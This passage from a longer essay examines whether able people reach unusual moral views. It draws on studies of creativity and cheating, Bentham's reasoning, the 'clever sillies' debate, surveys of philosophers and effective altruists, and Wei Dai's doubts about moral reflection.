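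Even if creativity does affect moral views, the effect of intelligence through creativity would be small. Suppose creativity correlates at 0.3 with having an unusual morality, an invented and probably generous figure, and intelligence matters only by making people more creative. Given a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and creativity, the correlation between intelligence and unusual morality would be 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If the most unusual 2.3% of moralities count as extreme, about 2.2% of people at IQ 100 would have one, and about 3.2% at IQ 130. A study of the general population would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a correlation.

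### Creativity and cheating

Most research on creativity and morals is about dishonesty. In *The Dark Side of Creativity*, Gino and Ariely (2012) reported five experiments in which creative people, and people nudged into thinking creatively, cheated more than others. Creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did. They argued that this is because creative people are better at inventing excuses for themselves.

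There are good reasons not to rely on this paper. In 2014 Francesca Gino and Scott Wiltermuth published "Evil Genius?", which claimed that the reverse is also true, that cheating makes people more creative. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, examined the data from the 2014 paper's fourth experiment, which had 178 participants. The spreadsheet appeared to be sorted by how many uses for an object each person had listed, but some cheaters' rows were out of order, which suggested that someone had changed their scores. As far as Simonsohn and his colleagues know, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data.

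The journal withdrew the paper and another of Gino's in 2023 at Harvard's request (Fortune, 2023). A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data.

Simonsohn and his colleagues set out evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers, which do not include *The Dark Side of Creativity*. But they also wrote that they believe many more of her papers contain fake data, "Perhaps dozens" (quoted in *Ted-talking purveyors of fake data who write books about lying and rule-breaking*, 2023). Journals have also retracted two of Dan Ariely's papers, one written with Gino, after outside researchers raised doubts about the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely has denied fabricating any data.

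Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023), an independent team, have since tested the claim with larger groups in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*. They asked 450 adults to think of a number from 1 to 8, then showed them a number. Participants earned 50p if they said the two matched, and nobody could check whether they were telling the truth. They then spent about ten minutes listing uses for objects, solving word puzzles that also call for creativity, or sorting labels by a fixed rule, and played again.

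Honest players would report a match one time in eight. About a quarter of participants reported one the first time and nearly half the second, which implies that roughly 16% lied at first and 41% later. The increase was about the same whichever task people had done. A separate test of verbal creativity didn't predict lying either.

This result is less decisive than the paper's title. The estimate is so imprecise that the creative tasks could have doubled the odds of claiming a match, compared with the sorting task, or cut them by more than a third. Reis and colleagues also mention an earlier study using the same game, in which people who considered themselves creative lied more, while people who did well on creativity tests lied less. If that holds up, some of the apparent link between creativity and dishonesty comes from people who have a high opinion of their own creativity.

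Reviews of the whole literature disagree. Storme, Celik and Myszkowski (2021), in *Creativity and unethicality*, combined 36 studies and found that more creative people tended to be more unethical, regardless of how the studies measured creativity. Their review was published before the retractions, so any of Gino's results it included counted in full. In the same month, *In Bounds but Out of the Box* (2021), a meta-analysis of 278 results from 23 articles, found that more ethical behaviour went with more creativity. Both findings could be correct, because the second review covered workplaces, where an honest manager may make staff more willing to suggest ideas.

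In another result that Reis and colleagues cite, creative employees broke their organisation's rules more than others only if being a moral person mattered little to them. This fits the amplification claim better than the originality claim, since creativity may have helped these employees do what they were already inclined to do.

### Breaking a rule and proposing a new one

These studies are about dishonesty rather than unusual moralities. Someone who lies for 50p usually agrees that lying is wrong and would object if a friend lied to them. They want an exception for themselves and hope nobody notices. A person with an original morality thinks that a rule is mistaken or missing, and that everyone else should change too. They often lose something by holding this view. The first person in a village to decide that eating animals is wrong, for example, gives up meat and comes to be seen as a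 nuisance.

An unusual moral principle can be hard to tell from an excuse from the outside. One of Storme and colleagues' explanations, quoted in UMBC's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* (2022), is that creative people expect their work to be so valuable that they feel entitled to break moral rules for it. They "tend to think that the end justifies the means". This is a moral principle rather than an excuse if they would let anyone, not just themselves, break the same rules for equally valuable work. We can't tell whether they would from a record of who cheated.

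A 2009 paper by Paul Bierly and two colleagues is probably the closest thing to a study of creative people's moral principles. In it, more creative people were more doubtful that any moral rules hold for everyone, but they also believed more strongly in avoiding harm to others. That combination doesn't look like an excuse for selfishness, though it is a fairly common outlook.

No study seems to have measured moral originality itself. Researchers could ask people to name a widely accepted moral rule they think is wrong, or an obligation that nearly everyone overlooks, and defend their answer. Judges could rate how unusual the answers are. A year later, the researchers could present objections and see who still holds their view. Comparing those results with measures of intelligence and divergent thinking would test the third step directly.

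### How Bentham reached two unusual views

Without such a study, people tend to argue from famous cases. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) is a good one because he wrote down his reasons at length. He was clearly very able, having entered Oxford at 12, and he held at least two moral views that most of his contemporaries would have found absurd or disgusting.

Sex between men was punishable by death in England when Bentham asked, in an essay of about 1785, what harm it did. Both partners consent, so he counted their pleasure as a gain and could find no victim. He argued that it doesn't frighten other people as robbery does, because anyone can refuse. He answered the claim that it made men weak by pointing out that the Greeks and Romans had practised it and were formidable soldiers. To the objection that it would reduce the population, he replied that celibacy would reduce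 it more, so by the same reasoning monks deserved an even harsher punishment.

After Bentham had dealt with these objections, only disgust remained as a reason for punishment. He thought disgust couldn't justify it, because a majority could then punish any taste or religion it disliked. He feared that publishing the essay would damage his reputation, and it didn't appear in print until 1978.

He did publish his view of animals, in a footnote to a book of 1789. He asked what could justify leaving them at the mercy of people who torment them. He argued that the ability to reason or communicate couldn't be the dividing line, since an adult horse or dog has more of both than a month-old baby. The question that mattered to him was "Can they suffer?" He still thought people could eat meat, because he believed that animals don't dread the future and may die more quickly at a butcher's hands than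 they would in nature.

Bentham used the same method in both cases. He assumed that only pleasure and pain matter for their own sake, asked who suffered and who benefited, and refused to make an exception for custom or disgust. He found the principle that actions should promote happiness in earlier writers such as Hume and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, but he followed it unusually far.

Bentham's reasoning was more like solving a logic problem than listing uses for a newspaper, because he worked from a few premises to a conclusion. If able people usually arrive at unusual moralities this way, those who start from the same principle should reach similar views, though people who start from other principles may reach very different ones. The clergyman William Paley, whose ethics textbook came out in 1785, also judged actions by their effect on happiness, but he believed that God willed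 happiness and relied on the Bible for permission to eat meat.

### The cranks nobody remembers

Bentham is famous partly because many people came to agree with him, which makes him a poor guide to what original moralists are usually like. Suppose 1,000 people each work out an original morality, and later generations come to accept 20 of these. If historians remember 15 of those 20 people and only 10 of the other 980, then 15 of the 25 remembered innovators (60%) will have been right by later standards, compared with 2% of all 1,000.

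The same selection happens within a single person's work. In the 1790s Bentham proposed a company that would run hundreds of workhouses and could detain beggars until they had worked off the cost of their keep. He defended this plan too by its effects on happiness, but admirers quote it less often than the footnote about animals. His French contemporary Charles Fourier is well known for arguing that a society's progress depends on the freedom of its women. He also planned communities that would guarantee everyone, however old or unattractive, a minimum of sexual satisfaction.

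Later generations also judge who was right by their own morality, and Bentham did a good deal to shape ours. If later opinion had rejected his view, people might now cite his essay as an example of a clever man reasoning his way to a monstrous conclusion.

Intelligence also affects who leaves a record. Bentham left tens of thousands of manuscript pages, while a farm labourer who reached the same conclusions in 1785 would probably have left none. We know about Benjamin Lay, a sailor and glove-maker with little schooling, largely because he was so hard to ignore. He refused to eat meat or use anything that slaves had produced, and he denounced slave-owning Quakers at their own meetings decades before Bentham wrote. Lay may have been very able, but nobody knows how many less articulate people had similar thoughts. If many did, the surviving record makes the link between intelligence and moral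 originality look stronger than it was.

### Clever people and common sense

The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton thinks able people arrive at unusual views about how to live, and that most of these views are silly. Charlton (2009) builds on Kanazawa's theory that intelligence evolved for solving new problems. Living with other people was not a new problem for our ancestors, so Charlton thinks evolution gave everyone good instincts for it, which he calls common sense. He argues that able people are so used to abstract reasoning that they use it to override these instincts, which would have served them better. In his account, they reach many different answers, whereas less able people all reach the same traditional one.

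This is a version of the originality claim, although Charlton doubts that such ideas are truly creative. He adds that able people hold these ideas weakly, because no strong feeling supports them, and soon move on to others. If so, few of these views would survive long reflection. Bentham is a counterexample, since he was still defending homosexuality in writing about 30 years after his 1785 essay.

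The second half of Charlton's argument leads to the opposite prediction about spread, that able people should disagree with their neighbours but agree with one another. He argues that able people now live and work mostly among themselves and want to show how clever they are. A physicist can do this by being right about something difficult. But ordinary people already understand human behaviour fairly well, so a social scientist has to contradict common sense, and will usually be wrong. Charlton thinks this is how whole elites came to share, and to enforce, the views he calls political correctness. The political views of the small group of gifted Germans were about as spread out as everyone else's, which fits neither prediction.

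Charlton offers no new data, and he describes the part about showing off as a hunch. He published the article in a journal he edited. Its publisher sacked him as editor in 2010 over a paper denying that HIV causes AIDS, according to Times Higher Education. He also admits that he is a "clever silly" himself, that he had nearly always been wrong before, and that he was only assuming he was now right.

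The larger weakness in Charlton's argument is his trust in common sense about morals. In 1785 it was common sense in England that men should hang for having sex with each other. If that judgment had come from an instinct all humans share, it shouldn't have changed so much in two centuries. Charlton also measures silliness partly by fertility, and points out that able people have fewer children. But a belief can be right even if it leaves someone with fewer descendants, as when it leads a person to die saving strangers.

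Woodley (2010), in *Are high-IQ individuals deficient in common sense?*, concluded that there was "no hard evidence" for Charlton's hypothesis. He accepted that people in some intellectual professions favour theories about society that the data contradict, but he thought these theories work as costly signals of altruism, displays that persuade others of someone's generosity because a selfish person wouldn't make the sacrifice. For example, a well-paid professor who demands higher taxes on the well paid looks generous. On this account, able people's unusual views should mostly lean toward equality and concern for the weak, rather than vary in all directions.

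Tanja Gabriele Baudson, who studies gifted people, raises a simpler objection in MinD-Magazin's *Die klugen Idioten*. People who do well on tests of social intelligence usually also have high IQs, which is hard to explain if abstract thinkers are bad at dealing with people. She adds that people need support from many others to reach a position of influence, so those who reach one can hardly be socially incompetent. But social skill doesn't make someone right about morals, so her objection doesn't settle whether able people's moral views are any better than other people's.

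Dutton and van der Linden (2015), in *Who are the "Clever Sillies"?*, point out that Charlton does not distinguish the people who originate strange ideas from the people who adopt them. They compare originators to artistic geniuses, who take large risks for a small chance of great success. Followers are more ordinary academics, who can look daring to outsiders while agreeing with the colleagues who decide on their promotion. Followers must greatly outnumber originators if an idea catches on. If a survey finds a rare moral view among philosophy professors, for example, most of those who hold it could have learned it from their colleagues.

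## Philosophers and effective altruists: what able people believe after long reflection

Moral philosophers think about right and wrong for a living. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and often change careers or give away a tenth of their income because of their conclusions. Few groups of able people have reflected on their morals for longer, so their views may be the closest we can get to those able people would hold after long reflection.

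Philosophers differ from the public in training, temperament and self-selection as well as in ability. They are probably well above average in ability, since people planning graduate study in philosophy get some of the highest verbal scores on the GRE, the usual American entrance test. They have spent years learning one style of argument, and they chose a subject in which much of the work is disagreeing with other people. Any of these differences could lead someone to unusual moral views. Effective altruists are also self-selected, partly for their moral views.

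### How philosophers divide

In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean toward more than one answer, so some rows add up to more than 100%.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
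| Turn a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Turn it 63%, don't 13%, other 23% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Push 22%, don't 56%, other 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk and eggs 27%, neither 18%, other 10% |

Virtue ethics starts from character and considers what an honest, generous or brave person would do. Virtue ethics has a small lead, but no theory comes near a majority. The gaps between the three theories are even smaller among philosophers who chose only one.

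Another decade of professional reflection did not bring philosophers noticeably closer to a common moral theory. Among the roughly 340 who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%. Deontology fell from 23% to 21% and virtue ethics rose from 16% to 19%, while more people declined to pick just one theory. These are net changes, so switches in opposite directions cancel out, and the 2020 form made it easier to choose several theories at once.

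Philosophers agree more about particular moral questions, which is the kind of agreement Parfit hoped for. In the same survey, 75% said capital punishment was impermissible and 18% said it was permissible. That year, 55% of Americans told Gallup they favoured the death penalty for murder. About 82% of the philosophers thought abortion in the first three months was permissible.

But shared politics would also explain this agreement. Asked to choose between capitalism and socialism, 53% of philosophers favoured socialism and 30% capitalism. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. On some issues, then, philosophers tend to agree with one another and disagree with many of the people around them, but we can't tell whether arguments or colleagues led them to their views.

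Specialists in moral theory are only slightly more likely than philosophers overall to think eating meat is impermissible (49% compared with 45%), which is not what we would expect if expertise made the difference. The biggest gap between specialists and other philosophers is in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Believers have an obvious reason to choose that field, so the gap probably shows how strongly self-selection can shape the opinions of a group of experts. But Bourget and Chalmers point out that studying a subject can also change a person's views on it.

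### The same dilemmas put to the public

The largest public comparison is a study by Edmond Awad and four colleagues, described in Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?*, which covered 42 countries. Marc Hauser and colleagues published an older web survey in 2007. (Harvard later found Hauser responsible for scientific misconduct, but in his research on monkeys.) To compare the three groups, we have to leave out philosophers who took neither side:

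| Group | Would turn the trolley | Would push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who took a side | 83% | 28% |
| Awad's volunteers | 81% | 51% |
| Hauser's volunteers | 85% | 12% |

Philosophers answer like everyone else about turning the trolley. They seem much less consequentialist about pushing the man than one public sample, and much more so than the other. But the questions differed, since Hauser asked whether pushing was permissible, while philosophers had to say what one ought to do. Neither public sample was representative, because people found the websites and chose to take part.

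These surveys also don't establish whether philosophers disagree with one another more than other people do. Two philosophers picked at random from those who took a side would disagree about the footbridge 40% of the time. The figure is 50% for Awad's volunteers and 21% for Hauser's.

Many philosophers also declined to take a side on the trolley question. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 8% were undecided, 6% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5% found the question too unclear. Online volunteers who have to press one of two buttons can't give any of those answers.

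### Why effective altruists are mostly consequentialists

Effective altruism developed around 2010, partly from Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give much more to the global poor. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 80% of those who answered the question about moral views leaned toward consequentialism, mostly utilitarianism, and only a few per cent leaned toward deontology. Close to half said they were vegetarian or vegan.

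Many effective altruists went to highly selective universities, and they argue about ethics for fun. If ability and reflection were enough to determine a person's moral theory, effective altruists and philosophers should be divided among moral theories in roughly the same way, but effective altruists are more united. A utilitarian could say that philosophers are the distorted group, because they have a career incentive to disagree with earlier work. That may be right, but effective altruists have social reasons to agree with one another, so the comparison can't show which group has reflected better.

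Self-selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose 31% of the people who might join are consequentialists, the same share as among philosophers. If consequentialists were about nine times as likely to join as everyone else, they would make up 80% of the movement. That is plausible for a movement that asks people to compare charities by how much good each pound does.

Lucius Caviola and his colleagues have studied who finds these ideas attractive. They distinguish a willingness to make sacrifices to help others, however distant, from a preference for the most effective way of helping over the one that feels best. The two traits are only weakly related, so a person can have one without the other. Active effective altruists tend to score high on both. If one person in ten scored high on each trait, and the traits were unrelated, only one in 100 would score high on both. A movement that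 recruited from that 1% would look united even if none of its members had ever changed their mind.

In a survey of New York University students, Caviola and colleagues found that most of those who agreed with the ideas of effective altruism had never heard of the movement, so their agreement can't have come from its books or meetings.

David Yaden and Derek Anderson gave 314 philosophers the questions from the 2009 survey along with some psychological measures. Those with more interest in numbers leaned more toward consequentialism, but personality in general predicted very little. People who like numbers may be better at seeing why five deaths are worse than one, or they may just be more comfortable with a theory that adds things up.

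Effective altruism probably shapes its members' moral views as well as attracting people who already hold them. People who join read the same few authors, make friends at the same conferences and sometimes depend on the same funders. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to ask people about their moral views before they joined and again some years later. Until someone does, the 80% figure is better evidence about who joins effective altruism than about what able people believe after long reflection.

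### When the order of the cases changes the answer

The surveys show what these people believe after years of reflection, but not how well they reflected. One check is whether irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read two cases, still affect their judgments. The order gives no reason to judge either case differently, so a considered view shouldn't depend on it.

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It even affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterward, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be acceptable to cause a death as a side effect but not as a means.

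In their second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effect. Nor was the effect any smaller among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem well, already had a stable opinion about it or specialised in it. These results answer much of the objection that people respond to surveys quickly and that real experts on these cases would do better. Philosophers were also as susceptible as other academics to the way a choice is worded, for instance whether a health programme "saves 200" of 600 people or lets 400 of them die.

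Bourget and Chalmers found the same thing in their survey. Among philosophers who took a side, about 89% would turn the trolley if they met that case before the footbridge, but only about 78% if they met the footbridge first. (One of the paper's tables prints these two figures under the wrong headings, but its text and a more detailed table give the direction.)

Nearly all of the shift came from people who refused to push the man. Among them, 33% also refused to turn the trolley if they had seen the footbridge case first, compared with 16.5% if they had seen it second. A natural explanation is that people who had just refused to kill one person to save five felt they had to refuse again to be consistent.

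This suggests that careful thinkers may still disagree once they are consistent. Rawls's method asks people to adjust their judgments until they fit together, and these philosophers may have been doing that. But if the result depends on which case they considered first, two people with the same initial intuitions and commitment to consistency can settle on different views.

Not all of philosophers' moral opinions appear to be this fragile. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, including the footbridge and moral theory, and found no reliable order effect. They then checked every pair in the survey. Apart from the two trolley cases, only one pair stood out, and that may have been due to chance. Philosophers' views on whether they are consequentialists are probably much steadier than their judgments about trolley cases.

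### What ethicists believe and what they eat

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and for some of these they also checked what people did. All three groups are professors, so large differences between them are more likely to come from studying ethics, or from being the kind of person who studies it, than from ability.

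Ethicists had stricter views on some issues. About 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. The gap is much larger than in the 2020 survey, perhaps because people can think something is somewhat bad without thinking it impermissible.

But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked whether people had eaten mammal at their last evening meal, 37% of ethicists said yes, as did about 38% of the whole sample. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both comparison groups on any of the eight issues.

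A later study of German-speaking professors got almost exactly the same results except on vegetarianism, according to Sneddon (2020). The German-speaking ethicists held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

The ethicists may not really hold the views they state. Someone who eats beef and says it is wrong may be reporting where an argument leads without having accepted the conclusion. However, people can also fail to act on views they sincerely hold, as smokers do when they think they ought to stop but keep smoking.

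Schwitzgebel has suggested instead that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. An ethicist who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong would then conclude that everyone is a bit worse than she had thought, and keep eating it. If he is right, reflection can make someone's moral opinions much more demanding without changing their behavior much, and we can't infer a group's considered moral views from its conduct.

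### A class on the ethics of meat

Comparisons between professors can't show whether studying ethics changes anyone, because people with strong moral opinions may be more likely to study it. Sneddon reviewed the research on professors and concluded that nobody had found evidence that the reflection involved in an ethics education affects behaviour. In the same year, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment that found such evidence.

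Researchers assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterward, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. If 29% of the meat group would have agreed anyway, the class changed the minds of about one in five of the rest.

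Students might have written what they thought their teachers wanted to read, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Students probably wouldn't order a different lunch to please a researcher. Before the class, 52% of larger purchases in both groups included meat. After the class, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat ethics and stayed at 52% among the others.

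The video might have changed people's views by upsetting them, so a follow-up with 730 students showed footage of factory farms to only half of them. All of the students read and discussed the article. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference.

This is the best evidence so far that moral argument changes people's views and, to some extent, what they do. The argument moved students toward a view that is still uncommon, as we would expect if reflection sometimes leads people away from the average morality. But the article made a good case for only one side, vegetarianism, and the students thought about it for just an hour or so. Some might have changed back after an equally good reply.

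The experiment could also be adapted to test the convergence claim. Researchers would present a good argument on each side and compare the change among students with high and low entrance scores. If abler students are better at judging arguments, the stronger argument should persuade more of them, whatever they thought at first. If ability mainly helps people defend what they already believe, the ablest meat-eaters should be the hardest to persuade.

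### What people say would change their minds

Most people don't expect to change their moral views. In a 2022 survey of about 1,000 American online workers, researchers asked about eight contentious issues, including abortion, eating meat and closing borders. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds in the next ten years, and the vast majority said they hadn't done so in the previous ten.

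The researchers also asked whether people would change their position if a relevant fact turned out differently. Most who thought early abortion acceptable said they would still think so even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. This could mean that they hold their views regardless of the facts, but their views may also never have depended on consciousness. Someone who bases the right to abortion on a woman's control over her own body, for example, would have no reason to change their mind. The researchers chose the facts that people had seemed to care about most in earlier, open-ended answers, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

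The same people were surprisingly willing to defer to a good process. They read about a future society in which everyone is far cleverer than the cleverest people today, better educated than professors, and trying to find the best solution. They then considered ways it might settle moral questions, such as voting, expert debate or thinking for a very long time. On average they agreed that most of these would produce good policies, even if the result was the opposite of their own view on abortion.

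This suggests that ordinary people have some respect for reflection by very able people, even if they don't expect to do much of it themselves. But people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and most of these participants expected each process to bring society closer to their own opinions. They might also find it harder to accept the conclusions of real philosophers who say they shouldn't eat meat than to promise to accept those of wise people who don't exist yet.

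### Wei Dai's doubt

If most people have little wish to revise their values, it may not make much sense to ask what they would believe after long reflection. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and the future of AI, made this argument in a 2021 post. He worried that people who work on AI safety assume everyone is like them. Such people suspect that they are confused about morality and are eager to find their real values by reasoning. He thinks this describes a small minority, mainly moral philosophers and the people he was writing for.

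He thinks that for most people morality is largely a competition for status. People adopt the values that earn respect in their group, and feel that they are seeing what is right. The competition can push a value to extremes. His example is respect for parents in China, which grew increasingly demanding until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. That morality was extreme by almost any standard, but people didn't need a high IQ to arrive at it.

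Wei Dai accepts that philosophers and effective altruists compete for status too, in groups that award it for clever arguments. This weakens the case for treating their views as what anybody would believe on reflection, because someone who wins respect by following an argument to a strange conclusion has a motive to find strange conclusions. Their conclusions could still be right, since a group that admires careful argument may well find more truth than one that admires self-mutilation.

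In a later comment, Wei Dai doubts that most people could reflect well even if they wanted to. He thinks the vast majority lack both the "raw cognitive capacity" and a reasonable philosophical tradition to work in. On this view, ability is necessary for good reflection but not sufficient, as in Kohlberg's theory. Wei Dai offers no data, and the students who bought less meat after an hour's discussion are some evidence that ordinary undergraduates can respond to a moral argument. He would presumably answer that responding to an argument is much easier than judging whether it is sound.

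A critic of Wei Dai has argued that reasoning is the riskier path, because intellectuals were often the most fervent believers in detailed systems such as communism, while many of their neighbours went along without taking them very seriously. On this account, more philosophy would produce more extreme moralities, but not necessarily better ones. Wei Dai answers that careful philosophical reasoning differs from what most intellectuals have done. He may be right, but people need some way to recognise careful reasoning before they know where it leads, since otherwise they can call any reasoning careful when they like its conclusion.
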